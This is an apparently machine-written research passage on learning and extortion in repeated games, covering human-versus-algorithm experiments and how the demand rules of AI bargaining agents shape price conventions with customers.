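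In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting and earned 1 each. The shaper instead steered its opponent into outcomes it could exploit, and did the same in matching pennies and chicken. Chicken is the closest of these games to bargaining, because one player has to give way. But the shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes, which its opponent did not, so its success can't be attributed to slower updating alone.

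### People against programmed learners

People can exploit a fixed learning rule too, often without knowing what it is. Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, had people play a market game against computers for 40 rounds. In each round, the person and the computer chose how much of the same product to make, and the price fell as their total output rose. With outputs of q for the person and r for the computer, the person's profit was:

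(108 − q − r) × q

This holds as long as total output isn't so high that the price reaches zero. A firm's best reply to an output of r is (108 − r)/2. If both firms play best replies to each other, each makes 36 units and earns 1,296. If one firm commits to 54 units, the other does best by making 27, and they earn 1,458 and 729 respectively.

Each computer followed one of five learning rules, mostly with some random variation. The researchers told people that they faced a computer with a fixed algorithm, but not which one. Altogether, 681 people played at least once, most of them over the internet for a place on a public score list. The average outputs in the main internet version were:

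| Computer's rule | People's output | Computer's output |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply to the person's last output | 52 | 28 |
| Best reply to the person's whole record (fictitious play) | 46 | 32 |
| Keep moving in whichever direction raised profit | 49 | 32 |
| Repeat outputs that have earned well (reinforcement) | 47 | 36 |
| Copy whichever side earned more last time | 46 | 48 |

People produced more than the first four computers and earned more. One participant produced 55 in every round against the best-reply computer, which soon settled near 27. Another cycled through outputs of about 108, 70, 54 and 42. The output of 108 drove the computer out of the market for a round, and the participant collected the profits over the next three. This cycle earned 1,520 per round on average, within two points of the best possible.

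Fictitious play was harder to exploit than the best-reply rule. People gained their lead over it gradually because each high output was only one entry in a growing record. Fictitious play was also the rule that best fitted language models' choices in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's naming games. A longer record in the context may therefore make an agent slower to exploit, but it doesn't rule out exploitation.

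First-time players mostly beat the computer, but against the first three rules in the table they earned slightly less than the 1,296 available in equilibrium. People who played again did better, earning more than 1,296 against best reply and fictitious play. Dürsch and colleagues also found that money made people less aggressive. Laboratory participants who received cash for their profits chose lower outputs than the internet players, though still well above 36 on average.

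Only the computer that copied the more successful player earned more than its human opponents. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) proves that in many two-player games, including Nash demand bargaining, no opponent can earn much more than an imitator. Suppose an imitator first demands 4 in the ten-unit game and its partner demands 6, which puts the partner two units ahead. The imitator then copies the demand for 6 and keeps it, because the partner never again earns more than the imitator in a round. The partner can then earn at most 4 per round, and it gets nothing if it demands more than 4.

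This reaction is quick and doesn't concede, but it can reduce the agent's own earnings. If the partner also insists on 6, both get nothing until the standoff ends. An imitator avoids being beaten but doesn't necessarily earn much. In the market experiment, profits fell over time for both the imitating computers and the people who played them.

### People against programs that extort

In these experiments, people gained by holding firm against programs that gave way. Other researchers tested whether people would give way to programs that held firm.

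In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against a program. Half played an extortionate program, and half played a generous one, which also rewarded cooperation but was not designed to earn more than its partner. The instructions didn't specify whether the opponent was a person or a computer.

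The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, as the theory predicts, but less than the generous programs. The strongly extortionate program earned €0.192 per round and the strongly generous one €0.237. People cooperated 34 per cent of the time with extortionate programs and 68 per cent of the time with generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generous programs.

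Each 10-percentage-point drop in people's cooperation with the strong extortioner cost them about €0.011 per round and cost the program €0.029. The researchers doubted that people simply needed more time to learn, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives to cooperate. They think a wish for fairness played a large part, and more than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions.

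Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, distinguished between these explanations. They tested the strong versions of both programs on 256 students, in eight groups of 32. Games lasted about 60 or about 500 rounds, and only half the students knew their opponent was a fixed computer program.

Extortion did better than generosity only when the game was long and people knew about the program. In that case, it earned 2.94 per round, against 2.26 for generosity. People's cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 76 per cent in the last 100. Over the final 60 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.13, more than it could have earned from constant mutual cooperation. In equally long games where people didn't know about the program, their cooperation with the extortioner fell over time.

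The generous program did poorly in the long games with informed players because some people took advantage of it. They cooperated with it about as often as with the extortioner (65 per cent of the time compared with 68), but its rule let them keep most of the benefit when they defected.

The two experiments are compatible. People resist an unfair partner if they think it may be a person, or if they have had little time to learn, and many give in to a program once they have seen that it doesn't change. An AI agent that holds firm might therefore gain from a law that makes it identify itself as an AI. But the students in Wang and colleagues' experiment knew that the program was fixed, and people can't learn that from a label such as "AI assistant". The students also couldn't leave, whereas a customer can often buy elsewhere.

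### How close these games are to the demand game

The market game is closer to bargaining than it looks. If each firm could produce only 54 or 27, its profits would match the two-strategy game with k at its upper limit of 2. If only one firm chose the high output, it would earn 1,458 and the other would earn 729. Both would earn nothing if both chose it, and 1,458 each if neither did. In the real experiment, people could choose any output up to 110, so they could test the other side's limits by raising output a little at a time. In the demand game, a player loses more by testing those limits, because somebody who demands 6 from a partner who wants 5 gets nothing.

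The prisoner's dilemma is less similar to bargaining, because each player can gain in the short run by defecting from an agreement. In the demand game, a player with 6 units can't get more by asking for 7 while the partner still asks for 4. An agent can therefore keep the larger share without finely tuned probabilities. It can demand 6 every time, and a partner who learns will demand 4.

That lesson should also be easier to learn. The extortion programs were partly random, and people took hundreds of rounds to adjust to them, while a demand that never changes becomes obvious after a few refusals. Concern for fairness could still slow people down, since they may refuse an unfair split to punish the agent. But refusing does less harm to the agent, relative to the person's own loss, when the demand is only slightly unfair. A person who refuses a 6–4 split loses 4 units and the agent loses 6,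 which is 1.5 for each unit the person gives up. That ratio was 2.6 for refusing the strong extortioner, and it is 4 for an 8–2 split.

### Why a fixed rule can still lose

All of these rules stayed fixed for the whole encounter, but some won and others lost. The best-reply computer and the frozen network lost because they gave the best reply to pressure, so their opponents had a reason to apply it. The extortion programs did better against people who had time to learn, because these people could improve their own payoffs only by cooperating more.

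Being slow is like moving first, as in Damore and Gore's model of hosts and symbionts. But a frozen agent commits to its whole response rule, not its opening demand. If the rule is "find out what this partner insists on and accept it", the partner chooses the outcome even though the agent committed first. The frozen-AI calculation left this out by assuming that the share x of selfish play stays the same whatever people do. With in-context adaptation, x depends on how people behave, and they can learn to lower it.

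A fixed rule can also protect a player from an unfair demand. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) fixed the partner's strategy and let the extortioner adapt, the reverse of the usual analysis. They identified "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner earns less the more unequal the split it tries to impose, so its best choice is to offer equal shares. One of these strategies is win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player repeats a move that paid well and switches after one that didn't. A player using this strategy changes its move often, so a fixed rule can resist extortion even when the player's moves vary from round to round.

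Unbending people may eventually give in, though. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Chen and Fu describe experiments in which extortionate human players could win a bonus for being more competitive. Their partners sometimes gave up trying to discipline them.

### Three tests for adaptation

To apply the bargaining models to an AI agent, we need to know which of its changes belong in the multiplier m. A change in the agent's behaviour counts as adaptation of the convention if it passes three tests:

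- **It outlasts the interaction.** A concession that disappears when the conversation ends leaves the next partner facing the same agent as before.
- **The agents that partners treat as one category share it.** People form expectations about "this shop's agent" or "AI agents", depending on what they can tell apart. A change in one small part of the category hardly affects what they expect.
- **It responds to payoffs.** A change made for any other reason can upset a convention, but it adds nothing to the adaptation rate.

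The same tests apply to people. A customer who gives up bargaining and pays today, but bargains again tomorrow, hasn't adapted either. A customer who remembers what worked and tells colleagues has begun to change how a group of customers behaves.

### The agent that opens at 6 and drops to 4

Suppose each conversation with the agent allows three attempts. Both sides state their demands simultaneously, and the conversation ends once the demands are compatible. A customer who asks for 4 gets it immediately. A customer who asks for 6 every time fails twice, then gets 6 on the third attempt because the agent has lowered its demand to 4. If we ignore the delay, the customer gains two units by holding out.

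The agent's drop to 4 fails the first test, because the next conversation opens at 6. It also fails the second, because a concession to one customer does not change what the other copies demand. It passes the third only in a narrow sense, because the agent responds to two failures in a row but would keep responding the same way even if this cost its owner money every day. The drop therefore adds nothing to m, and the AI side's adaptation rate is zero until somebody changes the rule.

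The customers' learning meets all three tests once they remember the trick and pass it on. If they learn at the illustrative speed used in the frozen-AI calculation, and the ten units are scaled down to three to make the payoffs comparable, the share of customers who hold out would rise from 10 to 90 per cent in about 146 encounters, or 29 days for people who deal with the agent five times a day. The agent's average take would fall from 5.8 to 4.2 units, even though its opening demand never changed.

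So both readings of this agent predict that people get the larger share, but only the second gives the right reason. An agent that opens at 6 and goes up to 7 after a refusal shows the difference. It changes its demand just as quickly, but customers learn to accept 4 straight away because waiting would leave them with 3. Knowing that an agent adapts within seconds therefore tells us little about who will benefit unless we also know whether it raises or lowers its demand after a refusal.

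The speed of the concession still matters as one of the terms on offer. If each failed attempt uses up 0.5 units' worth of a customer's time and trouble, holding out for two refusals leaves 5 units, compared with 4 from accepting. If the agent gave way only after five refusals and the conversation allowed that many, holding out would leave 3.5 units, so customers would do better to accept, just as they would if the agent never conceded.

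Other changes to the same agent give different results:

| Change | Outlasts the conversation | Shared across the category | Responds to payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent drops to 4 after two refusals | No | No | Only within the conversation |
| A stored note makes it open at 4 with one stubborn customer | Yes | No | Yes |
| The company sees poor results and tells it to stay at 6 | Yes | Yes, if customers recognise the company's agent | Yes |
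| A new version gives way after one refusal because the developer wanted it to be more polite | Yes | Yes, if the category is that model's agents | No |

The stored note changes the arrangement with only one customer. If the agent kept such notes on most customers, and most of them held out, the changes would add up to a new convention.

The company's decision to stay at 6 is a real adaptation, but it may lower earnings at first. If 30 per cent of customers are holding out, the firm agent gets nothing from them and earns 4.2 units on average, while the old rule would have earned 5.4. Once customers have learned about both rules, the firm agent earns 6 and the old rule would earn 4.

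That reward depends on customers recognising which agent they are dealing with. If they can't tell this company's agent from nine others that still drop to 4, holding out earns a customer 5.4 units on average. Customers then keep holding out, and the firm agent gets nothing from those who do. Accepting 4 would earn customers more only if more than a third of the agents were firm. A single company that wants to change the convention therefore has to make its agent recognisable or wait for enough competitors to make their agents firm too.
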